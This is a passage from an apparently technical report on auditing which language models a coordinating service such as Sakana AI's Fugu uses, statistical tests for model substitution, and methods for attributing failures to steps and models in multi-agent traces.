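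The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. According to his statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), the system could switch models mid-chat when the conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. It routed each message separately, and any switch was temporary.

Many of the complaints came from paying subscribers who had chosen a particular model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that users could not turn off the switching or easily tell when it happened. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user objected that the screen still displayed GPT-4o after the system had changed to GPT-5. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

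OpenAI had a reasonable motive for the switching and had given general notice of it, but users couldn't tell from that notice which model wrote a particular reply. OpenAI could have named the model on every message, since it ran both the router and the models and had no other company's secrets to protect. An operator like Sakana AI would also have to consider its agreements with several providers.

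Turley said that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." The Decoder noted that the switch became obvious only to users who asked. If the router chooses a model for each message, asking may not identify the model that wrote the earlier reply, because the question is itself a new message. A user might receive a reply about grief from one model, ask which model is active, and get an answer from another.

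A model's statement about its own identity is also poor evidence. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a hidden instruction that began "You are LLaMA", which made them much less likely to identify themselves correctly. When asked about technical details such as their size, models gave the right answer less than 5 percent of the time. OpenAI can supply ChatGPT with the correct name, but a worker in Fugu may have no source for its name except its training and the operator's prompt.

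### Clues in the settings and the bill

Customers of the standard version of Fugu can see which models are candidates in the menu that lets them exclude models. If they exclude one, they have Sakana AI's assurance that it will not be used. This may be enough for a company that only needs to keep its data away from a certain provider.

A customer who can choose the models in the pool could also run the same hundred database questions with and without Claude Opus, several times each to allow for chance. If the answers got clearly worse without Opus, then Opus had probably been answering many of those questions. This would show an overall pattern, but not which model wrote a given answer. The customer could settle that only by limiting the pool to a single model, which would leave the coordinator with no choice of models.

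Fugu Ultra and Fugu Max have fixed pools, so their customers can't run this experiment and have to rely on what Sakana AI chooses to publish. The company says that Fugu Ultra 2.0 does not use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, or OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, and that Fugu Max includes Nvidia's Nemotron models. It also expects to spend about two weeks on training and evaluation before it adds a newly released model, so an answer from the week of a model's release is unlikely to involve that model. Customers can use this information to rule out a few models, but they still don't know the rest of the pool.

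The bill can be a better clue, depending on how the operator sets the price.

| Service | Price | What a customer can infer from the bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's Auto Router | Standard rate of the model that answered | Whether the charge matches the model named in the response |
| Fugu, until January 5, 2027 | Rate of one underlying model | Possibly the most expensive model involved |
| Fugu, from January 5, 2027 | $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, or $7 and $35 for long contexts | Nothing about the models |
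| Fugu Ultra 2.0 | $5 and $30, or $10 and $45 for long contexts | Nothing about the models |
| Fugu Max | $2 and $6 | Nothing about the models |

Suppose a Fugu request uses 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. At model A's rates of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, it would cost 10 cents. At model B's rates of $2 and $10, it would cost 4 cents. A 10-cent bill would seem to show that A took part.

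However, Sakana AI describes the current rule in two ways. Its price list bases the rate on the top model "involved", which supports this inference. A longer explanation in the FAQ bases it on the top model in the pool that the customer has configured. Under that rule, a customer with both A and B in the pool would pay 10 cents even if only B was used, and would learn nothing new from the bill. A customer could find out which rule applies by checking whether the rate ever changes while the pool stays the same.

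From January 5, 2027, at 10:00 Japan time, Fugu's price will no longer depend on which models take part or how many. Customers will find their costs easier to predict, but they will lose one of the few clues to which models handled each request.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

A customer can also look for evidence in the answers themselves. Researchers have developed several statistical tests for model substitution, in which a service advertises one model and secretly uses another, usually a cheaper one. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest service, and its power is how often it detects a dishonest one.

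The most direct approach is a two-sample test, which compares answers from the service with answers from a genuine copy of the advertised model. Cai and colleagues used a version developed by Gao, Liang and Guestrin. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

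MMD² = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the genuine answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If two answers match at 12 positions on average, whether they come from the same group or different groups, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from the same group match at 12 but answers from different groups match at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the result, repeating this a thousand times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the service is running something else.

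The test often misses differences that are small or occasional. Cai and colleagues used it to look for quantized models, which store their weights with less precision to save memory. On smaller models, the test detected the quantized version less than 20% of the time, even when that version wrote every answer. On larger models, it did no better than chance when the quantized version wrote a fifth of the answers. Honest services can also fail the test, because different software for running the same model can produce noticeably different text.

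Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduced the number of paid requests and made the audit harder for a provider to spot. The auditor sends each prompt to the service only once and uses ordinary prompts from real conversations. The test has four steps:

1. For each prompt, collect one answer from the service and 100 from a genuine copy of the model on the auditor's own computer.
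2. Score every answer by how far down the genuine model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to be.
3. Find the rank of the service's answer among the 100. If it scores higher than 37 of them, with no ties, its rank is 0.37.
4. Repeat for 100 prompts and check whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 100, so the ranks should be evenly spread. Too many ranks near one end suggest a different model. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged the test's power over that range. For three models with 4-bit quantization, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64. For the milder 8-bit quantization, it was at most 0.13. Hidden prompts meant to disable a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 or more.

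Honest providers also complicate both tests, because they may use different temperatures, add repetition penalties or insert a default system prompt, each of which changes the text. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that allows for such differences. It is based on the idea that an honest provider's settings shift all the answers together, while occasional substitution adds individual answers that look out of place.

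The auditor first runs each answer through the advertised model and measures how surprising each token is to it. The score for an answer is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token *t*, Hₜ is the expected surprise under the advertised model at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. A typical answer from the advertised model scores near zero. A high score means the answer contains words that model would rarely produce.

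The auditor then adjusts the temperature in this calculation until the scores for the whole batch are centred on zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on this count, the auditor simulates honest services with 16 to 19 different combinations of settings and chooses the strictest limit that all of them would pass about 95 percent of the time. In the main tests, this limit allowed five to eight such answers out of 200.

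Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 ordinary honest endpoints (addresses where providers serve a model). Each served one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 0.069. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method had at least a 0.69 probability of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

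The power was 0.42, 0.33 and 0.00 in the other three settings, where the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. The test is therefore weakest when the two models are closely related, as they would be if a provider quietly kept an old version in service. It still did far better than the two earlier methods. When Mei and colleagues calibrated versions of those methods on the same range of honest settings, both had zero power against 10 percent substitution by the main substitute models.

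### Why these tests work poorly on a coordinator

All three tests need a claim to check, such as "this service runs Qwen3.8-27B." Sakana AI makes no such claim about any single answer from Fugu. If an auditor tested Fugu against GPT-5.5 and correctly found a difference, the auditor would learn nothing from it, because Fugu is supposed to use other models as well.

An auditor could instead ask whether a particular model, such as GPT-5.5, wrote any of the answers. The rank test and API-TAIL both need the model's weights, so they can't be used on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two-sample test can work with closed models, since the auditor can buy genuine answers from the provider, but it has the most trouble with mixtures. The move toward open models in Fugu Ultra 2.0 and Fugu Max should help if the auditor knows which ones to try.

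The mix of models also depends on the request. An auditor who sent Fugu a batch of chemistry questions might find mostly Gemini, while a customer who used it for programming would be getting mostly GPT-5.5. The audit would therefore have to use the customer's own requests, and its result would still describe the batch rather than any one answer. It could also miss a model that Fugu rarely used. If Fugu sent 1 percent of requests to a certain model, a batch of 200 would contain two of that model's answers on average, but would have a 13 percent chance of containing none. Finding no answers from a provider's model therefore could not assure a customer that the provider had never received its data.

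With Fugu-Ultra, the auditor does not know which subtasks and earlier replies the workers were responding to. An unknown prompt can change the result of an audit. In *API-TAIL*, one endpoint served the advertised model but added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with longer ones. A coordinator's instruction would usually change the text far more than a standard system prompt would.

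As with watermarks, the audit may cover only the last worker's reply. If Gemini solves a problem and GPT-5.5 rewrites the solution, the wording will point to GPT-5.5.

An auditor could also train a classifier to recognise the style of each candidate model, instead of testing for one named model. This works well for models that differ a lot. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy, and larger and smaller models from the same series with about 80 percent. In their own tests with quantized versions of the same model, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The classifier can also only choose among the models it was trained on, so it will misidentify any model in Fugu's pool that the auditor didn't include.

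Even a good classifier would often get a full workflow wrong. Suppose an auditor had the reply from every step of a five-step workflow and could identify each model with 90 percent accuracy, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. In the other 41 percent of runs, the reconstruction would name at least one wrong model, with no indication of which step was wrong. To get all five right in 95 percent of runs, the auditor would need about 99 percent accuracy at each step. Real errors would probably not be independent, because workers quote and imitate the replies they read, so one misleading passage could cause errors at several steps.

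### Whether the customer may run an audit at all

A customer who tries these methods on Fugu may also break the contract. Sakana AI's (2026) terms of service, in force since September 28, prohibit analysing or reverse engineering the service and its mechanisms, extracting data from it and probing it for vulnerabilities. The company may suspend a customer without notice if it reasonably concludes that the customer has done any of this or is likely to. The same terms would bind an independent auditor who opened an account.

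The terms seem to allow customers to read their bills, exclude models through the menu and compare the quality of answers. They even require customers to verify an answer's accuracy before using it. But a statistical test to reveal which models Fugu selects looks very much like the analysis of its mechanisms that the terms prohibit. Training a classifier on Fugu's answers could also violate a separate ban on using the service to develop new machine-learning models.

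Sakana AI understandably wants to stop competitors from copying its coordinator, and an auditor's queries could look just like a competitor's. The ban makes no exception for a customer who only wants to know where its data went. Such a customer would do better to negotiate, before signing, for a list of the models behind each answer, which would be far more reliable than anything it could infer from the text. Sakana AI already offers large customers special arrangements for models and providers.

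## Locating the step and the model that caused a failure

An operator with a full trace knows which model performed each step, so it does not need the statistical tests a customer would have to use. It still has to find which step made the run fail, a task researchers call failure attribution.

Most work on the subject uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let τ be the recorded run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Suppose that component *i* acted at step *t*, and that an investigator replaces this action with a correct one. The earlier steps stay the same, the later steps can change, and the result is a new run, τ(i,t). The action was a decisive error if

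Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

A mistake is decisive if the run failed and correcting that one mistake would have made it succeed. Many mistakes are not decisive. For example, if a worker searches the wrong website before finding the right one, correcting the first search would save time without changing the outcome.

When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang, Yin and colleagues select the earliest, as do *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) and *DCFA* (2026). According to *DCFA*, the earliest decisive error is the most useful place to start a repair.

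Researchers differ on what should happen to the steps after the corrected one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues imagine adjusting them so that they are correct too, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, rerun them from the corrected step. An investigator can do a rerun in practice, but its result, like that of any replay, depends partly on chance.

### Two rules for placing the blame

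Chen and colleagues, who built the TraceElephant collection, use a different rule. They look for the point at which failure became inevitable:

t* = the smallest *t* such that every possible continuation after step *t* fails

They still count a mistake as recoverable if a later component is meant to catch it. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to catch it, so they attribute the failure to the verifier.

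Without this addition, the formula would be hard to use. A capable worker could in principle discard all earlier work and start again, so failure would rarely become inevitable before the last step.

The two rules can assign the same failure to different models. In the package-server run, Claude Opus 4.8 found the faults in GPT-5.5's server and the false reachability check. Suppose instead that Opus had reported no serious risks, GPT-5.5 had added some finishing touches, and the customer had received a server that did not work. Both errors would be decisive, because either a correct build in step 1 or a correct inspection in step 2 would have prevented the failure. GPT-5.5 would be to blame under the earliest-error rule, and Opus under the missed-recovery rule.

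Whether Opus is at fault depends on whether the coordinator asked it to check anything. The table compares three possible plans. In each one, GPT-5.5 makes the same mistake and the customer gets the same broken server.

| What the coordinator ordered after the build | Earliest decisive error | Last missed chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Opus lists the risks and finds none | GPT-5.5, step 1 | Opus, step 2 |
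| Nothing | GPT-5.5, step 1 | GPT-5.5, step 1 |
| Opus writes instructions for users of the server | GPT-5.5, step 1 | GPT-5.5, step 1 |

In the third plan, Opus might well have noticed the fault while writing the instructions, but finding faults was not its job.

Even in the first plan, the answer depends on the wording of the subtask. Opus had to list the risks in GPT-5.5's implementation. It is debatable whether this included rerunning a test that GPT-5.5 had reported as passed. In the real run, Opus found the false check only after it had noticed other problems. An investigator who applies the missed-recovery rule therefore needs the coordinator's instructions as well as the workers' replies.

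The earliest-error rule is more useful for finding where faults enter an operator's runs, and the missed-recovery rule is more useful for finding out whether the operator's checks work. Neither rule shows whether the coordinator's decision to order a check, or not to, was right.

### How automated methods search a trace

The simplest automated methods give the trace to a language model (the judge) and ask it where the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared three ways of doing this.

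The judge can read the whole trace at once and name a component and a step as the cause of the failure. This method uses the fewest tokens, about 17,000 for each of the longer runs in the tests. The judge can use evidence from late in the trace to recognise an early mistake, but it has to pick one step from perhaps a hundred.

Alternatively, the judge can read the log one step at a time and decide after each step whether it contains the mistake. The search ends at the first step the judge flags, so a single false alarm produces a wrong answer, and the judge never sees the later steps. This method took about 88,000 tokens because the judge reread the growing log each time.

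In a binary search, the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. A log of 128 steps takes seven decisions. The search used about 35,000 tokens. If an early decision is wrong, the judge can't go back.

Chen and colleagues also let the judge work as an agent that searches the trace with tools. It can view the outputs of all steps, open the full input and output of any step, and submit its answer. In the altered package-server run, such an agent could skim the three replies, open step 1 to see what GPT-5.5 based its confirmation on, then open step 2 to see what Opus had been asked to do.

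Their most elaborate method also replays the task. The searching agent proposes up to three suspected steps and describes what each should have produced. Software then reruns the task up to a suspected step, changes that step's input to steer the worker away from the mistake, and checks whether the next three steps improve.

The replay stops there because Chen and colleagues found that many runs fail later for other reasons, even after a useful correction. Stopping early makes the test cheaper to run and less noisy, but it no longer tests the definition, because it shows only that the worker behaved better for a few steps, not whether the customer would have received a working result.

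### How accurate the methods are

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested their three methods on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Software assembled 126 of the systems, each a small team of agents for one task, with logs of at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents whose logs run from 5 to 130 steps. The tasks were practical questions that required searching the web or reading files.

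With GPT-4o as the judge, reading everything at once was the best method for identifying the agent responsible, at 53.5 percent accuracy, and reading step by step was the best for finding the step, at 14.2 percent. On the short runs, a judge that read everything at once found the right step at most 13.5 percent of the time, worse than the 19.1 percent expected from guessing.

On the long runs, combining the two methods raised step accuracy from 7.9 to 12.3 percent and used about 149,000 tokens per run. The judge first identified a component from the whole log and then went through only that component's steps.

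Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer and was close to zero for logs of more than 90 steps. A judge that read the whole log still came within five steps of the correct step in 43 percent of the long runs, which would at least help a person decide where to start reading.

The methods were more reliable across many runs than on any single run. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the component that most often caused Magentic-One to fail. An operator could therefore use them to learn which part of its system needs work long before it could rely on them to explain a particular customer's complaint.

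Who&When contains only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 percent of its cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from these outputs alone. For TraceElephant, they recorded full traces of 380 runs, of which 220 failed. The failures came from Magentic-One, from agent teams assembled by the same software as those in Who&When, and from SWE-agent, a single-agent system for repairing software. The judge was again GPT-4o. The table gives its accuracy in percent, with and without access to the task's correct answer.

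| Method, with full traces | Agent, answer known | Step, answer known | Agent, answer unknown | Step, answer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.2 | 28.1 | 58.0 | 22.7 |
| Step by step | 60.9 | 16.7 | 54.0 | 12.5 |
| Binary search | 38.9 | 12.9 | 37.4 | 9.1 |
| Searching agent | 65.9 | 30.3 | 59.1 | 26.1 |
| Searching agent with replay | 66.7 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 27.6 |

When the searching agent was given the correct answer but otherwise only the outputs, its accuracy fell to about 54 percent for the component and 17 percent for the step. The record therefore improved accuracy much more than the replay, which helped the agent locate the right step in only about six more of the 220 failures. An operator handling a complaint often doesn't have the correct answer, so the last two columns are closer to its situation.

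Having the judge read a trace step by step was the best way to find the failing step in Who&When. It did poorly on the longer traces used by Chen and colleagues, who suggest that the length overloaded the judge. An operator should therefore test these methods on its own traces before choosing one.

Early errors were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, accuracy in identifying the faulty step was 8 percent for errors in the first third of a run and 52 percent for those in the last third. A bad plan can look reasonable until the steps that depend on it fail. Planning and orchestrating components caused 18 to 29 percent of failures, depending on the system, so the difficulty of finding early errors matters for any service in which a coordinator makes the plan at the start.

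Newer judges do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) tested recent models on Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the short runs, at 52 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on the long runs, at 39 percent. Claude Opus 5 named the right component in 82 percent of the long runs.

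The test sets were probably small, with 28 long runs and 63 short ones, about half of each group in Who&When. I infer these sizes from the reported percentages, which are all multiples of 1/28 for the long runs and 1/63 for the short runs. If so, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long runs by a single run. The 39 percent on long runs would be 11 of 28, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 58 percent. For 33 of 63 short runs, the interval is about 40 to 64 percent.

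Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently better at this task, which holds among the seven small open models they tested. But all five commercial models found the right step in at least 25 percent of the long runs, while none of the small models exceeded 11 percent when prompted in the same way. The improvement since 2025 also looks real, although Who&When has been public since then and some of its labels may be in the newer models' training data.

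A Fugu-Ultra workflow has at most five steps, so it resembles the short runs in number of steps. But a worker can make any number of function calls within a step, and an investigator may have to search those too.

### Trained tracers, dependency graphs and repeated runs

To improve on a general-purpose judge, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, specifically for failure attribution. They automatically produced the thousands of labelled failures that training required. For each failed run, a second model was given the correct answer and proposed a small correction to each step in turn, and software reran the rest of the task after each correction. They labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the cause of the failure. They also corrupted one step in runs that had succeeded, and if a run then failed, they labelled the corrupted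 step as the cause.

Training brought AgenTracer-8B, a small model, roughly level with Claude Sonnet 4, a large general model from the same year, at finding the step that caused a failure. In Who&When's long runs, AgenTracer-8B found the right step 20.7 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 found it 19.0 percent of the time. In the short runs, AgenTracer-8B found it 42.9 percent of the time when given the correct answer and 37.3 percent without it, compared with 40.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Before training, the small model found the right step in at most 3.5 percent of the long runs and 5.6 percent of the short ones.

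Labels made by rerunning failed tasks can identify the wrong step as the cause if some of those tasks would succeed on a second attempt anyway. Suppose one rerun in five succeeds regardless of the correction. If the real error came at step six or later, the procedure would still identify one of the first five steps as the cause 67 percent of the time, because 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Several reruns at each step would reduce this risk but require several times as much computation.

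*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a lightweight program that gives each step an error score without generating an answer, and adjusts the score for the step's position in the run. On Who&When, it identified the faulty step more accurately than the methods based on language models and took 79 percent less time than the fastest of them. The adjustment for position might not transfer to other systems, because in TraceElephant errors came mostly near the start of runs in the hand-built systems but were spread throughout the runs of the automatically assembled teams.

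*DCFA* and *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* turn long logs into graphs. Each step is a node linked to the steps that depended on it, so that a judge can follow the links instead of searching the entire log. With Fugu-Ultra, the operator would not have to infer most of these links, because the access lists show which replies each worker could read. Links taken from these lists would still miss influences that come through the customer's machine, such as the orphaned process in the package-server run.

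FAMAS (Chen et al., 2025) runs a failed task many times and compares the resulting traces, a technique borrowed from software debugging. An action that appeared in nine of ten failed runs and one of ten successful runs would be strongly suspected of causing the failure. A trained coordinator complicates the comparison because it may make a different plan on each run.

Chen and colleagues found no runnable code for AgenTracer, FAMAS, GraphTracer or ECHO, so they tried to rebuild all four methods. They could not match the published results and left the methods out of their comparison. Their reconstructions may be at fault, but the published gains remain unconfirmed.

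### Information that a judge's answer leaves out

Zheng and colleagues also investigated why small models do so badly at this task. A judge might fail because it has no internal information that distinguishes the faulty step from the others, or because it has that information but does not use it in its answer.

They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The judge processed a failed run, and the researchers recorded its hidden state *x* at the end of each step. The probe gave each step a score:

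s(x) = w · x̂ + b

Here x̂ is the rescaled hidden state, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned from runs whose faulty step is known. The probe predicts that the step with the highest score is the faulty one.

On the short runs, the seven small models found the right step 11 to 24 percent of the time, even with the best of three prompting methods for each. Probes on the same models found it 37 to 48 percent of the time. On the long runs, the ranges were 4 to 18 percent for prompting and 18 to 29 percent for probes.

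The models' internal activity therefore contains information about the faulty step that their answers do not convey. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples from the same collection and the prompted models were not. A probe may have learned where annotators tend to place the error or which kinds of step they choose. The researchers also trained separate probes at two points in every layer, so choosing the best one on such small test sets would inflate the result.

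They then tried to get the information into the answer with a technique they call grafting. It works on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. Some heads concentrate on the faulty step unusually often, and others strongly influence the step number the model writes. At the end of a new run, a vote among the first type of heads selects a step, and software adds a signal for that step to the second type. Step accuracy rose to 22–38 percent on the short runs and 11–29 percent on the long ones.

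Both techniques require access to the judge's internal activity, but an operator with closed workers can still use them by having an open model examine what the workers wrote. The operator would gain little from this for now, because GPT-5.6 Terra with an ordinary prompt scored higher on both the short and the long runs than any of the small models did with a probe. The finding would matter more if probes improved a large open model by a similar amount, which Zheng and colleagues did not test.

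### What the labels are worth

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with labels that people assigned, and people often disagree about what caused a failure. Chen and colleagues measured how well their annotators agreed before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, so annotators disagreed about the step 36 percent as much as they would have by chance.

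The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. In both projects, the annotators discussed the uncertain cases until everyone accepted one answer. Discussion can correct an annotator's mistake, but it can also hide that two answers were reasonable.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues, introduces MP-Bench, a collection built to preserve such disagreements. Three experts independently examined every step of 289 runs and marked the steps they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the task should have been done. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while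 another would accept an attempt to solve the problem in code.

These experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so the figures don't show how often they would have disagreed about the single most important one. Still, the figures show that a judge's answer may be reasonable even when it differs from the label. If step accuracy is 52 percent, some of the other 48 percent of answers may therefore still be useful.

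The paper goes further and attributes the poor results on Who&When mainly to that dataset's single labels. When the researchers asked models to rank the suspicious steps, the rankings matched the experts' much better than random ones did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. But the researchers changed both the measure and the models, and a ranking can earn partial credit where a single answer would be wrong. The labels probably explain some of the poor results on Who&When, but this experiment can't show how much.

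Combining the answers of three judges also worked better than asking one judge three times, especially when the judges came from different model families. On the long runs, the best trio scored 0.50, against 0.44 for the best single model. An operator could use such a ranking to choose what a person reads first. The experts needed about 31 minutes for a long run and 14 for a short one, which is practical after a serious failure but not for thousands of routine complaints.

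The labels also depend on which rule the annotators use. Who&When's annotators looked for the earliest decisive error, while TraceElephant's considered missed recoveries. In the altered package-server run, a judge that named GPT-5.5 would be correct under Who&When's rule but not under TraceElephant's.

### Agents that share one model

A service like Fugu raises the question of whether GPT-5.5, Opus or Gemini caused a failure. The benchmarks are of little help in answering this, because their "agents" are mostly roles played by the same model. The automatically assembled teams in Who&When all used GPT-4o, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that the Magentic-One runs also used it. TraceElephant's labels identify components, such as a planner or a web browser, rather than the models behind them.

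This hardly matters in one respect, because a full trace records which model performed each step, so an investigator who finds the right step has also found the model. But the methods find the right step much less often than the right component, and they can get the component right by luck. GPT-5.5 performed two of the three steps in the package-server run, so a judge that picked a step at random would name it two times out of three. A judge that always named the model with the most steps could achieve a respectable agent accuracy without reading the trace.

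An agent's role also helps the judge work out which agent made a mistake. A web-browsing agent opens pages and a coding agent edits files, so their mistakes look different. When two models do similar work in the same run, the judge can't use that difference to tell them apart.

Another untested risk is that a judge may be more lenient towards some models than others. Zhang, Yin and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o to judge runs produced by GPT-4o, which can't show whether a judge favours some models over others, so attribution to a particular company's model is largely untested. If an operator used an OpenAI model to decide whether GPT-5.5 or Opus caused a failure, Anthropic would have reason to ask for a check by a different judge.

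An operator could test, at modest cost, whether a judge detects errors equally well in different companies' output. The operator could take successful runs, corrupt one step in each, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did, and vary which worker performed that step. If the judge found the planted error more often in one company's output than in another's, the operator would know not to rely on that judge alone.

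### Errors made jointly

Under both rules, the investigator blames a single step, which works poorly for some failures. Suppose one worker builds a package server that nobody can reach, and another prepares a package file that nobody can install. Repairing only one of them would not fix the failure. If the remaining steps stay as they were, neither error is decisive, so there is no earliest decisive error to find. If the investigator corrects the later steps too, as Zhang, Yin and colleagues propose, all the blame falls on whichever worker went first.

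The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that the definition can be extended to failures with several interacting causes. *ASCon* (2026) does this by asking for a list of every faulty component, with its faulty steps and the type of failure. Such a list would include both defects in this example but not how much each contributed.

The Shapley value is one way to assign such weights. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. To apply it to a failure, one starts from a run with no errors, adds the errors one at a time, and records how much each raises the chance of failure. That increase can depend on the order in which the errors are added, so an error's share is its average increase over all possible orders.

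For the altered package-server run, let B be GPT-5.5's faulty build and C be Opus's missed check. Suppose that repeated replays gave these chances of failure (the numbers are invented):

| Errors present | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| B only | 0.1 |
| C only | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 |

A faulty build alone seldom causes failure, because a careful check usually leads to a repair. A careless check alone does no harm, because there is nothing to find. The shares are:

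Share of B = ½ × (0.1 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0) = 0.5

Share of C = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

They add up to the full 0.9, with 56 percent due to GPT-5.5 and 44 percent to Opus. This seems a fairer description of the failure than either rule gives.

The calculation takes many runs because it needs the chance of failure for every combination of errors. Five suspected errors have 32 combinations, and replaying each one 20 times would take 640 runs. The investigator must also decide what a correct version of each step would have been, and the experts who labelled MP-Bench often disagreed about this.

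Like the missed-recovery rule, the shares depend on the coordinator's plan. Suppose a run fails only if the builder and every checker make a mistake. The builder's share is then a half with one checker but a third with two, although its error is the same. If Opus performed both checks, its combined share would rise to two thirds. An operator could therefore shift blame from one provider's model to another's by ordering more checks.

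## Telling a poor choice of model from a poor answer by the model

Attribution methods identify the worker that made a mistake, but the coordinator may have been wrong to choose that worker. Suppose Fugu sends a chemistry question to GPT-5.5 and the answer is wrong. GPT-5.5 may have made a mistake on a kind of question it usually gets right. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been much more likely to get it right, which would make this a routing error. Or the question may have been too hard for every model in the pool.

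The operator can't tell from the trace whether the router chose a poor worker or the chosen worker gave a poor answer, because the trace records only what that worker did. The operator also needs to know how the other workers would have done.

### What coordinators learn from

Fugu's training starts with exactly this information, from the repeated runs of every worker on the training questions. Sakana AI averaged each worker's scores on a question, and a formula called a softmax turned the averages into target probabilities:

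p(j) = exp(rⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(rₖ/τ), summed over all workers k

Here rⱼ is the average score of worker *j*, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the targets favour the best worker. In an invented example, three workers have average scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the temperature is 0.3. The exponentials are e³, e² and e¹, or 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives targets of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training then brings the coordinator's probabilities close to these targets. The operator can look up whether a choice was good for any of these questions.

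In the second stage, Sakana AI tuned the coordinator on longer tasks based on real sessions with coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. The coordinator chose a worker at every turn, and the whole task scored 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An evolutionary algorithm created many slightly altered copies of the coordinator, averaged each copy's score over repeated runs, and blended the best copies into the next version.

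A copy that chose badly at turn 3 and recovered at turn 9 gets full credit for the run. Sakana AI sees an advantage in not having to rank the workers at each turn, because reliable rankings would be hard to produce. But without those rankings, the second stage produces no record of which worker should have acted at each turn.

Fugu-Ultra's training leaves the same gap. A workflow earns 1 if its final result is correct, 0.5 if the result is wrong, and 0 if the software can't read the plan. The coordinator writes several workflows for the same request, and the training method compares each reward *r* with the others:

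A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four workflows receive rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the normalized rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes everything in the first two plans more likely and everything in the last two less likely. A pointless second step in a successful workflow gets the same +1 as the step that solved the problem. Over thousands of workflows, pointless steps should gain little, because they also appear in failed workflows. But the reward for a single workflow doesn't indicate which worker or instruction was at fault.

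This problem is older than coordinators of language models. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) describes networks in which a router and the modules it selects learn together. Early in training, the router cannot identify which module caused an improvement, and it may never learn anything useful.

Some operators also train for low cost. In *xRouter* (2025), by Qian, Liu and colleagues, the reward is:

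R = success × (K − λC)

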